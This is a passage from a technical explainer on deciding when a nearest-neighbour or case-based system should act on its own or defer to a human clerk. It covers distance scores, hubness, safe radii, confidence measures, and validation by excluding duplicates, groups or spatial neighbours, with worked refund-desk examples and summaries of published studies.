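If the system uses the distance to the nearest past case, one similar case is enough for it to act. This is useful if that case is a sound precedent, but dangerous if it is a typing error or a one-off favour to an angry customer. Using the distance to the k-th nearest case requires k similar cases, so one stray record isn't enough. However, a new case will always look unfamiliar if it belongs to a group with fewer than k past cases. If the shop has handled only four piano returns and k is 5, the fifth nearest case must be something other than a piano, so even a routine piano return will go to the clerk. Averaging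 the distances to the k nearest cases is a compromise, though one very close case can still pull the average down.

Sun and colleagues found that the k-th distance and the average performed about equally well on ImageNet. They preferred the k-th distance because it can be read as an estimate of density. A short distance to the k-th case means many cases are packed into a small space. Later descriptions of the method don't always use the k-th distance. *Catalyst* (2026), for instance, defines the score as the average, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another's version.

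The best k depends on the size of the case base. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and cut k to 10, the share of wrongly accepted images rose by less than a percentage point. Sampling reduces the computation needed for the search, but it can remove rare cases entirely. ImageNet has about 1,000 images per class, so a 1% sample still has about ten of each, while a 1% sample of the shop's cases would probably include none of the four pianos.

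### Why local density matters

A single threshold treats a distance of 0.3 the same way in every category. Suppose the shop has thousands of past requests about phone covers, typically 0.05 from their neighbours, and a few dozen about musical instruments, typically 0.6 from theirs. A new request at 0.3 from its neighbours would be much farther from past cases than usual if it were about phone covers, but closer than usual if it were about instruments.

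A relative measure compares the distance with what is normal nearby. The best-known one is the local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues published in 2000. It works as follows:

1. For each neighbour of the new case, find the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest case.
2. Compare this with the distance between the neighbour and the new case, and keep the larger of the two.
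3. Average the results over the k neighbours. The local density of the new case is 1 divided by this average.
4. Compute the local density of each neighbour in the same way. The factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the new case.

A factor near 1 means that the case is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours, and a much higher factor means that it is isolated. Among the phone covers, the neighbours have a density of about 1/0.05 = 20 and the new request has a density of about 1/0.3 = 3.3, so the factor is 6. Among the instruments, step 2 replaces the distance of 0.3 with 0.6, so the new request and its neighbours all have a density of about 1/0.6 = 1.7, and the factor is 1.

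The drawback for a gate is that the instrument request passes because distances in its region are long, but long distances also mean that the system has few close precedents to copy. A designer can guard against this by also setting an absolute limit on distance. The evidence for the local outlier factor is also weak. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, compared with 11% for the plain k-th distance on the same embeddings. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it scored 53 and nearest neighbours scored 51, both little better than guessing.

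### What happens in many dimensions

An embedding with 1,000 numbers places each case in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where distances behave differently from those on a map. One effect is that they become nearly equal. Suppose every number in every embedding is an independent random draw from the same bell curve, and the case base holds 1,000 cases. For a typical new case, the distances are roughly:

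| Dimensions | Nearest past case | Farthest past case | Farthest ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 4.7 | about 70 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 1.1 |

The nearest case stands out clearly in two dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it is barely closer than the farthest. This happens because a distance in 1,000 dimensions adds up 1,000 separate differences, and their random variations largely cancel out. With a threshold of 41, the gate would defer the new case, while at 48 the whole case base would lie within the threshold. Real embeddings are less extreme because their numbers are related to one another, so the cases vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of dimensions suggests.

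The other effect is that a few cases, called hubs, become neighbours of almost everything. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this with the same random data. In many dimensions, two random arrows are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths:

|x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|².

With 1,000 dimensions, a typical squared length is 1,000, so two typical cases are about √2,000 = 44.7 apart. A past case slightly nearer the centre, with a squared length of 900, is about √1,900 = 43.6 from almost any typical new case. Nearly all the distances lie between 42 and 47, so this difference of 1.1 is large enough to make the central case a near neighbour of many new cases, even when it has nothing else in common with them.

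Salvy and colleagues also found hubs in real embeddings of images and music. They counted how often each item appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. Without hubs, the most popular 1% of items would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average item, and fewer than 1% would never appear. In the least affected set of images, the most popular 1% appeared 4.4 times as often as average, and 10% of items never appeared. In the most affected set, those figures were 16.6 times and 31%. At a refund desk, a hub case that was decided wrongly would spread its mistake to many unrelated requests, and a good precedent might never come up.

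Collecting more cases doesn't remove hubs, because they come from the uneven density of the data. Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't remove them either, unless it also discards information. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) groups the remedies into centring, which is meant to spread the data evenly so that no case is in the middle, and scaling, which adjusts the distances. A simple form of scaling divides the distance between cases i and j by √(μᵢ μⱼ), where μ is a case's average distance to its nearest neighbours. Suppose μ is 1 for the new case. A hub at distance 0.5 with μ = 0.25 moves out to 0.5/√0.25 = 1.0. An ordinary case at distance 0.8 with μ = 1 stays at 0.8, so it is now nearer than the hub.

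The table shows how well some remedies worked for Salvy and colleagues, averaged over 17 combinations of dataset and embedding.

| Remedy | Popularity of the top 1% (average item = 1) | Items that are never neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Dividing embeddings by their length | 6.0 | 12% |
| Scaling, one pass | 3.1 | 3% |
| Scaling, repeated passes | 1.7 | 0% |

Dividing by length, which helped Sun and colleagues so much, removes only part of the problem. Repeated scaling removes nearly all of it, but it can't be used directly in a gate because, for a new case, it gives the order of the neighbours but no corrected distance to compare with a threshold. Salvy and colleagues developed an extra procedure to get that distance, but they tested it on judging computer-generated images and other data, not on decisions. Scaling also evens out density, so like the local outlier factor,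 it can make a case with only remote precedents look well supported. The calculation compares every past case with every other, so doubling the case base roughly quadruples the computation.

Some hubs may not need correcting. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have focused on removing hubs and paid little attention to whether they are always harmful. For example, a plain request about a faulty kettle may be close to hundreds of others because hundreds of customers had the same problem.

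## Does a short distance mean the decision is likely to be right?

Copying a past decision works if similar cases have the same right answer, which is true only when they are similar enough. Each past case has a radius within which the right decision stays the same, equal to the distance to the closest possible case with a different right answer. If the past decision was right, copying it is certain to be right inside this radius. Outside it, the copied decision may be right or wrong.

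### The safe radius

Suppose the shop refunds returned goods up to day 30 after delivery and refuses them from day 31. The only feature is the day of the return, and 10 days count as a distance of 1. The case base holds refunds on days 12 and 29 and a refusal on day 45. The day-12 refund has a safe radius of 1.9, because the first day with a different right answer is day 31. The day-29 refund has a safe radius of only 0.2. With τ = 0.5, the system copies the day-29 refund to returns on days 31, 32 and 33 and gets all three wrong.

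Anyone who uses a single threshold τ for the whole case base therefore assumes that every past case has a safe radius of at least τ. The shop could make this true by lowering τ to 0.2, which would prevent the three mistakes. But the system would then send a return on day 20 to the clerk, although copying either refund would have been right.

Giving each past case its own threshold would solve the problem if anyone knew the radii. The case base gives only an upper limit on each radius, the distance to the nearest past case with a different decision. For the day-29 refund this is 1.6, eight times the true radius. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that a similar radius exists around nearly every new case, and that a system with enough past cases inside it will very probably make the best possible decision. This doesn't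 help a designer choose τ, because the radius depends on where the right decision changes, which nobody knows in advance.

### Numeric answers

When the answer is a number, a copied answer is rarely exactly right, so what matters is the size of the error. Suppose the shop pays partial refunds for worn goods, and the right amount never changes by more than L dollars per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If f(x) is the right amount for the new case and f(x₁) is the right amount for its nearest neighbour, then

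|f(x) − f(x₁)| ≤ L · d.

With L = $50 and d = 0.2, the copied amount is wrong by at most $10. A shop that tolerates errors of up to $5 would set τ = 5/50 = 0.1. If the clerk who handled the past case was off by $3, the maximum error at d = 0.2 rises to $13.

The bound needs a value of L that holds everywhere, and a single sudden change rules that out. If the right amount drops from $40 to nothing at midnight on day 30, no finite L works. The designer also can't calculate L from the case base, because the steepest change between two past cases gives only a minimum for L. There may be a steeper change between them. Balsubramani and colleagues likewise object that smoothness assumptions in general can't be checked from a sample.

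A designer can check whether similar cases tend to have similar answers. *Assessing Case Base Quality* (Premraj and Shepperd, 2005) proposes doing this with Mantel's randomisation test before the system goes into use. The test computes how strongly the distances between cases correlate with the differences between their answers, then shuffles the answers many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong. Because the result describes the case base as a whole, even a good one puts no limit on the error in any one case.

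Chemists have checked this tendency in models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. A common way to measure the similarity of two molecules is to list the structural fragments in each and divide the number they share by the number that occur in either. Two molecules with 30 and 40 fragments, 28 of them shared, have a similarity of 28/42, or 0.67. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) found two measures that helped tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones across 20 sets of activity data. These were the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules nearby.

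This is good evidence for distance, since Sheridan and colleagues used varied data from the drug company Merck, where they worked. However, they measured accuracy as a root-mean-square error, a kind of average over many molecules, which can be low even if there are a few large mistakes. Two very similar molecules can have very different activity, which chemists call an activity cliff and which is the chemical equivalent of day 30 and day 31.

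### The spam filter

Delany and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of whether nearness predicts correct decisions, using a case-based spam filter called ECUE. ECUE labels a message as spam only if all of its k nearest neighbours are spam. Users still had to search the spam folder for legitimate mail, so Delany and colleagues tried to mark part of the folder as certain spam that nobody would need to check. For this gate, coverage is the share of spam predictions marked as certain.

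They used five datasets taken from two people's mail, with an average of about 700 messages each. They removed one message at a time, classified it using the rest, and computed five measures of confidence from its neighbours. One measure is the average position of the k nearest unlike neighbours, here legitimate messages, in the list of all neighbours ordered by distance:

(1/k) Σ (position of the i-th nearest legitimate message).

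If k = 1 and the first legitimate message is fifth in the list, the score is 5. Another measure is the similarity ratio within k:

(total similarity to spam among the k nearest) / (1 + total similarity to legitimate mail among the k nearest).

Three spam neighbours with similarities of 80, 70 and 60 give a score of 210. If the third neighbour is legitimate instead, the score falls to 150/61, or about 2.5.

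For each measure and dataset, Delany and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 15 and chose the threshold that marked the most spam as certain without including any legitimate messages. The table shows the resulting coverage.

| Measure | Average of five datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of nearest legitimate messages | 51.8% | 23% |
| Similarity to k nearest spam ÷ similarity to k nearest legitimate messages | 49.0% | 16% |
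| Similarity ratio within k | 54.8% | 21% |
| Total similarity to spam within k | 53.4% | 21% |
| Average similarity to spam within k | 49.8% | 20% |
| Certain if any of the five passes its threshold | 79.1% | 55% |

The 54.8% figure may be a mistake, since the five results behind it average 53.8%. No single measure was dependable. The similarity ratio within k marked 91% of spam predictions as certain on one dataset and 21% on another. The scores of a support vector machine were also unreliable, marking 63.8% as certain on average but only 29% on the worst dataset. The scores of a naive Bayes classifier, then the usual choice for spam, marked none as certain on two datasets because some legitimate messages had the highest possible spam score.

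The thresholds also varied widely, from 58 to 991 for the similarity ratio within k. Much of this variation is due to k, because the measure adds up similarities and the best k ranged from 1 to 14. Dividing each threshold by its k still leaves a range from 51 to 90, so a threshold tuned on one person's mail could be badly wrong for another's.

Delany and colleagues warn that these figures are very optimistic, because they used the same messages to set the thresholds and to test them. This inflates the results for the combined measure in particular. None of its five parts marked legitimate mail as certain spam on those messages, so the combined measure could not do so either. On new mail, it will make that mistake whenever any one of the five does.

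They therefore tested the combined measure on two further datasets. They used the first 1,000 messages in each dataset to set the thresholds, then tested them on the following eight months of mail in one and six months in the other. In both datasets, the filter marked 85% of its spam predictions as certain. It wrongly marked four legitimate messages as certain in one dataset and six in the other. Half of these ten messages came from mailing lists or web registrations, but the rest were important, including a quotation for a hire car.

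Ten mistakes among thousands of messages is a low accepted-case error. But the published percentages imply that the filter put only about 34 legitimate messages in the spam folder, so about 30% of these mistakes were in the part of the folder that nobody needed to check. The test also updated the case base and the thresholds after every mistake in that part, although in practice a user would have no reason to look there.

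### Using the neighbours' decisions

William Cheetham and Price had similar difficulties a year earlier. According to Delany and colleagues, Cheetham and Price described 12 indicators of confidence for nearest-neighbour systems and found that none was robust on its own. They used a decision tree, a series of simple tests learned from past results, to combine the indicators. Even then, some predictions labelled as confident were wrong, and Cheetham and Price stressed that the method would need updating as the problems changed.

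In *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) list five of Cheetham's indicators: the similarity of the closest case with the proposed solution, the number and percentage of the k nearest cases that share this solution, and the total and average similarity of those matching cases. All five depend on what people decided in the neighbouring cases as well as on how close those cases are.

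Gates and colleagues used a case-based system to provide a second opinion on a neural network or other opaque model. They scored each answer by a weighted average. The best weights they found were 3.0 for the closeness of the two systems' answers and 0.25 for the case-based system's confidence in its own answer. In these tests, whether the precedents led to the same answer mattered much more than how strongly they supported it.

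The trust score from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, also checks a classifier against its precedents. For each possible decision, it first discards the most isolated past cases, which may be errors. The score is then

(distance to the nearest past case with any other decision) / (distance to the nearest past case with the classifier's decision).

Suppose a kettle request is 0.05 from a past refund and 0.60 from a past refusal. If the classifier recommends a refund, the score is 0.60/0.05 = 12. If it recommends a refusal, the score is 0.05/0.60 = 0.08, a strong warning. The score is closely related to Dasarathy's ratio and shares its weakness of ignoring how far away both past cases are.

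Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. They point out that this agreement is not the same as being right. When two clerks disagreed over headphones because of a smell that no field records, even the best possible classifier would often be wrong.

On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified both right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as a network's accuracy increased with training. On larger image collections, the score brought little or no improvement, and on CIFAR-100 the result was essentially negative.

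Balsubramani and colleagues' own rule relies only on agreement among the neighbours. A past refund counts as +1 and a refusal as −1. The system adds neighbours one at a time, starting with the nearest, and stops as soon as the absolute value of their average exceeds A/√k, where k is the number of neighbours so far and A sets how cautious the system is. If that never happens, it answers "don't know". With A = 2, five unanimous neighbours are enough, because their average has an absolute value of 1, which exceeds 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. If one of the first five disagrees and the rest agree, the system needs eight neighbours.

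In a test on images of letters, a higher A generally raised accuracy and lowered coverage. Accuracy also fell steadily for cases that needed many more neighbours than usual, so the number of neighbours needed is a sign of likely error. Like Hellman's test of agreement, though, the rule ignores how far away the neighbours are. The designer should also limit k. If the shop refunds 70% of all requests, adding more neighbours to an evenly divided group will eventually produce a majority for refunds, and the system will answer "refund" based on cases unrelated to the request.

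### Distance compared with the model's confidence

Many systems already have a classifier that reports its own confidence. For image classifiers, distance mostly does no better than that confidence and adds nothing to it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that no published method in its comparison beat the classifier's highest class probability across a realistic range of failures.

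In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether distance separates right predictions from wrong ones, using a network that classified 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, the wrong one had lower confidence (the highest class probability) 92% of the time. It was farther from the centre of its predicted class 82% of the time. A score combining distance with two confidence scores ranked the pairs correctly 88% of the time, which is worse than confidence alone. Among the 5,000 predictions that each score rated most trustworthy, there were 8 mistakes with confidence, 48 with distance and 34 with the combination.

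With thresholds designed to keep the error rate on accepted cases below 5%, the network could act on 85% of images using the best confidence score and 62% using distance. Gogulapati trained only one network, on one dataset, and measured distance to a centre, whereas a distance gate would measure it to individual past cases. The result is a good reason not to add a weak distance score to a good confidence score, but it doesn't establish whether distance to the nearest past cases would be useful.

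Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested nearest neighbours with ImageNet classifiers on 77 harder sets of images, including blurred photographs and drawings. The table shows the average percentage chance that a score rates a randomly chosen wrong prediction as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one. Each of the three columns is a different network.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
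|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Trust score | 82.6 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Deep nearest neighbours | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Shin and Kim's combination | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |

On two of the three networks, plain nearest-neighbour distance was about as good as chance at predicting whether a decision was right. The trust score, which also takes the decisions into account, did far better, but still not as well as confidence.

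Shin and Kim argue that distance and confidence largely measure the same thing. Training separates the embeddings by class, and the network computes its confidence from those embeddings. In their experiments, measuring distance only to past cases of the predicted class improved a distance score by 5.6 percentage points. Once they combined the score with confidence, the benefit shrank to about 0.2 points.

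Their own method is therefore meant to capture what confidence misses. It removes the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image that the network had correctly assigned to the predicted class. Combining this distance with confidence gave small but consistent gains of 0.1 to 0.9 points, and the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons across five networks. The method can't detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

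The "distance" a method measures may not be a distance to past cases. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, measure how far a network's output probabilities are from the average output for the predicted class. They defer any prediction that is at least as far from that average as the closest known mistake. This cutoff resembles the spam filter's zero-error thresholds, but the distance here is a form of model confidence.

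### Spotting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors

Deep nearest neighbours did well in early tests on unfamiliar images, but did little better than guessing in two of Shin and Kim's three tests. The early tests measured how well the method separated new kinds of input from old ones, while Shin and Kim's measured how well it separated wrong decisions from right ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) already scored the two tasks separately, but people can easily take success in one as evidence for the other.

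Among the ten refund requests in the first table, request 10 is unfamiliar but the copied decision is right, while request 2 is familiar but the copied decision is wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would defer request 10 to a human and let the system act on request 2, whereas a perfect predictor of errors would let the system act on request 10 and defer request 2.

The best method for spotting unfamiliar inputs is often not the best for finding errors. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the highest class probability was the best of the scores tested for finding misclassified images, but not for spotting unfamiliar ones. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains part of the difference. A familiar input near the boundary between classes gets a low class probability, so a detector that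 relies on confidence may mistake it for an unfamiliar one. Distance avoids this confusion, but the classifier is most likely to be wrong on these same familiar inputs near the boundary.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting likely errors are overlapping tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector it tested was much worse at distinguishing unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones than from correctly classified familiar ones. So the detectors often scored misclassified images as somewhat unfamiliar.

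Distance is an imperfect measure even of how unfamiliar a case is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these methods check whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, not whether the input is of a new kind. The two can differ when the features leave out what is new, such as the fire damage that a search for weights might ignore.

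Unfamiliarity is most useful for predicting errors when no past decision could be right. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must misclassify a horse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that the highest class probability was usually the best predictor of errors or close to it. The main exception was when the test included new classes, where it no longer ranked reliably that high.

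How much a distance gate helps therefore depends on how many unfamiliar cases arrive. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the system gets 60 familiar ones wrong, and another 50 are of a new kind for which following any past decision would be a mistake. A perfect test for unfamiliar cases would defer those 50, reducing the error rate among the requests the system still decides from 11% to 6.3%. If only five requests were of the new kind, the rate would fall from 6.5% to 6.0%. Either way, the system would still make the 60 mistakes on familiar requests.

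## What changes when the most similar cases are excluded?

A designer needs test cases with known right answers to measure how often copied decisions are right, and the easiest place to find them is the case base itself. But a kettle request taken from the case base has itself as its nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so the system will copy the clerk's decision on that request. Removing the request may not help much, because nearly identical ones may remain. The customer may have complained twice, or one clerk may have refunded thirty customers in an afternoon for kettles from the same faulty batch. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the system will handle next month's requests well.

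### Removing the case, its copies and its group

The mildest remedy is leave-one-out testing, in which the system decides each past case using all the others. Delany and colleagues tested their spam filter this way. For systems that average the numeric answers of k neighbours, *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) gives a shortcut. The designer keeps every case, averages over k + 1 neighbours instead of k, and multiplies the mean squared error by (k + 1)²/k². This works because each case is its own nearest neighbour and supplies one of the k + 1 answers, which shrinks its error to k/(k + 1) of what it would be if the case were left out. Suppose k = 1 and the shop paid $40 for a worn coat and $30 for the most similar coat. Their average is $35, which is $5 below the first coat's price. Multiplying that error by (k + 1)/k, which is 2 here, gives $10,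 the error with the first coat left out.

Leave-one-out testing removes the case being tested but leaves any copies of it in the collection. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such copies in the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network on the training images and used its embeddings to find the nearest training image to each test image. They then inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, because a distance cutoff would have flagged many pairs that were not duplicates. Of the 10,000 test images in each collection, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate among the training images. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a change in colour, position or scale.

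Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images. The table shows the error rates of one of their networks, ResNet-110.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Only those with a duplicate in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| Test set with duplicates replaced | 5.8% | 29.2% |

Excluding the duplicates raised the error rate of six networks by an average of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the duplicates had lowered all their error rates about equally. The original results are therefore still useful for choosing between networks, but a designer who has promised an error rate below 27% needs the rate measured without duplicates.

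Duplicates inflate accuracy most when the remaining cases are much harder, so their share alone doesn't determine the effect. *Training on test data* (2019) describes a similar clean-up that removed 6% of the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell only from 84.4% to 84.0%.

Cases can also be related without being copies. Two complaints from one customer may describe different goods but share her account history, her writing style and the clerk who usually handles them. The remedy is to leave out the whole group, so that the system can't use her other complaints when it decides one of them. Chemists often do this by holding out all molecules with the same scaffold, the ring structure at a molecule's core. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests* describes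 a geographic equivalent for large forest plots that surveyors had divided into subplots. For each subplot tested, the method excluded training data within 100 metres, which removed the immediately neighbouring subplots.

Weis (2015), in *A Case Based Reasoning Approach for Answer Reranking in Question Answering*, measured how a case-based system's accuracy changes when the matching group is excluded. Each past case was a question, a candidate answer and a person's verdict on whether that answer was correct. The case base held 254 German questions with more than 15,000 candidate answers. Weis had already removed duplicates because they match perfectly and distort the results. The overall score in the table averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect candidates, so giving every candidate the same verdict would score 50%.

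| Test | Overall | Correct candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Question already in the case base, new candidate answer | 73% | 56% |
| All cases with that question deleted | 59% | 29% |
| Question deleted, case base pruned to suit the test questions | 87% | 96% |
| Separate test questions, unpruned case base | 56% | 23% |
| Separate test questions, pruned case base | 55% | 29% |

Deleting the matching question removed most of the system's advantage over a constant verdict. That advantage can return unnoticed when past cases are pruned. Weis had a program delete cases that led to wrong verdicts, and the overall score jumped to 87%, although the system still had no access to the question being tested. But the program had used the test questions to decide what to delete, and on separate questions pruning made no difference to the overall score. A designer who holds out a group must therefore also hold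 it out of every earlier step, including choosing the weights, cleaning up the case base and choosing the threshold.

### Excluding everything within a radius

Group exclusion needs a label, such as a customer number, that identifies the related cases. Where there is no label, the designer can remove every past case within a radius r of the test case. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (2020) calls r the dead zone radius. Applied to a distance gate with threshold τ, the test works like this:

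1. Start with r = 0.
2. Take a test case with a known right answer. Remove it from the case base, along with every past case at a distance less than r.
3. Find the nearest remaining case and copy its decision.
4. Record whether the decision is wrong and whether the distance is below τ, in which case the system would have acted alone.
5. Put the removed cases back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every test case.
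6. Increase r and start again from step 2.

The result is a curve of error and coverage against r. The invented figures below are for 100 refund requests and two possible thresholds.

| r | Wrong decisions with no gate | τ = 0.3: acted alone (wrong) | τ = 0.5: acted alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 75 (3) | 90 (4) |
| 0.1 | 8 | 68 (3) | 86 (4) |
| 0.2 | 10 | 55 (3) | 80 (5) |
| 0.3 | 17 | 0 | 70 (11) |
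| 0.4 | 26 | 0 | 50 (12) |
| 0.5 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

A sound gate defers before the error rises. With τ = 0.3, the accepted-case error is still only 5.5% at r = 0.2, and by the time copying becomes unreliable, the system has passed every request to the clerk. With τ = 0.5, the system still acts on half the requests at r = 0.4 and gets 24% of those wrong. An ordinary leave-one-out test, the row for r = 0, would not have revealed this problem. In that row, the looser threshold looks better because it has higher coverage and both thresholds have an accepted-case error of about 4%.

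Coverage must reach zero by r = τ, because no remaining case is then close enough. The gate is therefore certain to close, and the test measures only how bad the decisions become before it does. A designer can learn more by excluding cases by a criterion other than the gate's own distance, such as product line or date. If the shop removes all other kettle requests and the error triples while coverage stays at 90%, the distance doesn't reflect a difference that affects the decisions.

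*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) reports a radius test on a model of forest biomass in central Africa. Foresters had measured 11.8 million trees, giving biomass figures for about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide. A random forest model predicted each square's biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. Ploton and colleagues tested it on 1,000 squares, each time removing all the training squares within a given radius of the test square on the ground. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in biomass that the model predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is about as good as always predicting the average.

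| Training squares removed | R² |
|---|---|
| None except the test square | 0.50 |
| Within 50 km | about 0.15 |
| Within 100 km or more | close to 0 |

A conventional test that held out random squares gave an R² of 0.53, which would have suggested a useful map. But squares up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass, so nearly every test square had training squares close enough to predict its biomass from. Two further experiments support this explanation. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every radius, and a model given only the satellite, climate and terrain data could work out a square's position to within about 25 km. In effect, the biomass model located each square and returned the typical biomass of the area.

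The radius test can take a lot of computation. *The global biogeography of tree leaf form and habit* repeated it at a series of radii from 10 metres to 500 km and trained 9,781 models for each radius. A case-based system with fixed features needs no retraining. It can sort the neighbours of each test case once and, for each radius r, skip to the first neighbour that is far enough away.

### A case without its neighbours is not a new case

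A kettle request keeps some advantages even after all its neighbours are removed from the case base. The shop designed its form for goods like kettles, the embedding model may have trained on hundreds of kettle complaints, and the remaining toaster requests fall under the same refund policy. The burned piano has none of these advantages, so the system may do worse on it than on the isolated kettle, even if both are at distance 0.4 from the nearest past case. The designer can retrain the embedding model without the excluded cases, but a kettle would still be an ordinary thing to return.

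Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how far exclusion falls short when the available cases differ from those the system will be used on. They studied crop maps made from satellite data. Field teams check such maps against fields they have visited, which tend to be large and easy to reach. In five European regions, farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every declared parcel of land, so the researchers could calculate a classifier's true performance and compare it with estimates from a biased sample.

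The study simulated six rules for collecting labels, such as favouring large parcels or staying within one pilot area, and drew 1,000 labelled parcels each time. The table shows how much four methods overestimated performance under the rule that caused the most trouble in each region. Performance is measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the main crop and to all other crops. A negative figure is an underestimate.

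| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Bouches-du-Rhône | Hérault | Osnabrück |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out random parcels | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Hold out 5 km blocks | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Match embedding distances to those in the whole region | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| Hold out random parcels, weight the results | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

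Holding out blocks barely helped in Vaucluse, Goriška and Hérault. Matching distances removed at most a quarter of the error there and overcorrected in Bouches-du-Rhône. Both methods change which parcels the classifier learns from, but they still test it on parcels the field team chose. If the team skipped small parcels, the test will contain very few of them, no matter which parcels are removed from the training data.

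Weighting did better because it changes how much each test parcel counts. A separate model estimates q, the probability that a parcel with given features came from the labelled sample rather than from the region as a whole, and the parcel then gets a weight of (1 − q)/q. A parcel with q = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with q = 0.2, a kind that the team rarely visited, has a weight of 4. But a few heavily weighted parcels can dominate the result. Under the worst collection rules, the 1,000 labelled parcels carried only as much information as 48 to 95 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't estimate the error rate for conditions that have no labels, such as fire damage at a piano shop that has never had a request about it.

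Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large errors, so these figures are near the upper end. They found an even larger change in a Kenyan dataset collected along roads with helmet-mounted cameras. The tests always kept the two labels from each photograph together, a form of group exclusion, but the estimated score was still 0.93. Holding out 5 km blocks reduced it to 0.76, and a refined version of the weighting method reduced it to 0.61. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82, because the weighted estimate relied on the equivalent of only 20 of the 2,478 labels.

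### Duplicates and the threshold

Duplicates inflate accuracy estimates, but their effect on the threshold depends on how the designer sets it. Suppose the case base holds 100 requests. Forty of them form 20 pairs of near-copies, 0.02 apart, and the other 60 have their nearest neighbour at 0.30. The average nearest-neighbour distance is

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.188.

Under Chernova and Veloso's rule, which multiplies this average by three, the threshold is 0.56. If the shop deletes one request from each pair and each of the remaining 80 has its nearest neighbour at 0.30, the threshold rises to 0.90. The system would then accept a new request at distance 0.7 that it would previously have deferred, although the deletions added no past requests near it.

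If a shop sets its threshold by error rate, duplicates make the threshold too lenient rather than too strict. Suppose the system always decides the 40 near-copies correctly and gets 10% of the other 60 requests wrong. A threshold just above 0.30 then appears to give an error rate of 6%, and a shop with a limit of 8% would adopt it. Without the duplicates, all 80 requests depend on a neighbour at 0.30, the error rate is 10%, and the shop would have to choose a lower threshold. Whichever rule a shop uses to set its threshold, it has to recompute the threshold after a clean-up and check the errors near the new value.

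### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, connect the threshold directly to the way the designer tested the system. They wanted to mark the parts of an environmental map where a model's published error can be expected to hold, which they call the area of applicability. Chemists have a similar concept, the domain of applicability. The method uses cross-validation, in which the designer divides the cases into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. It has five steps:

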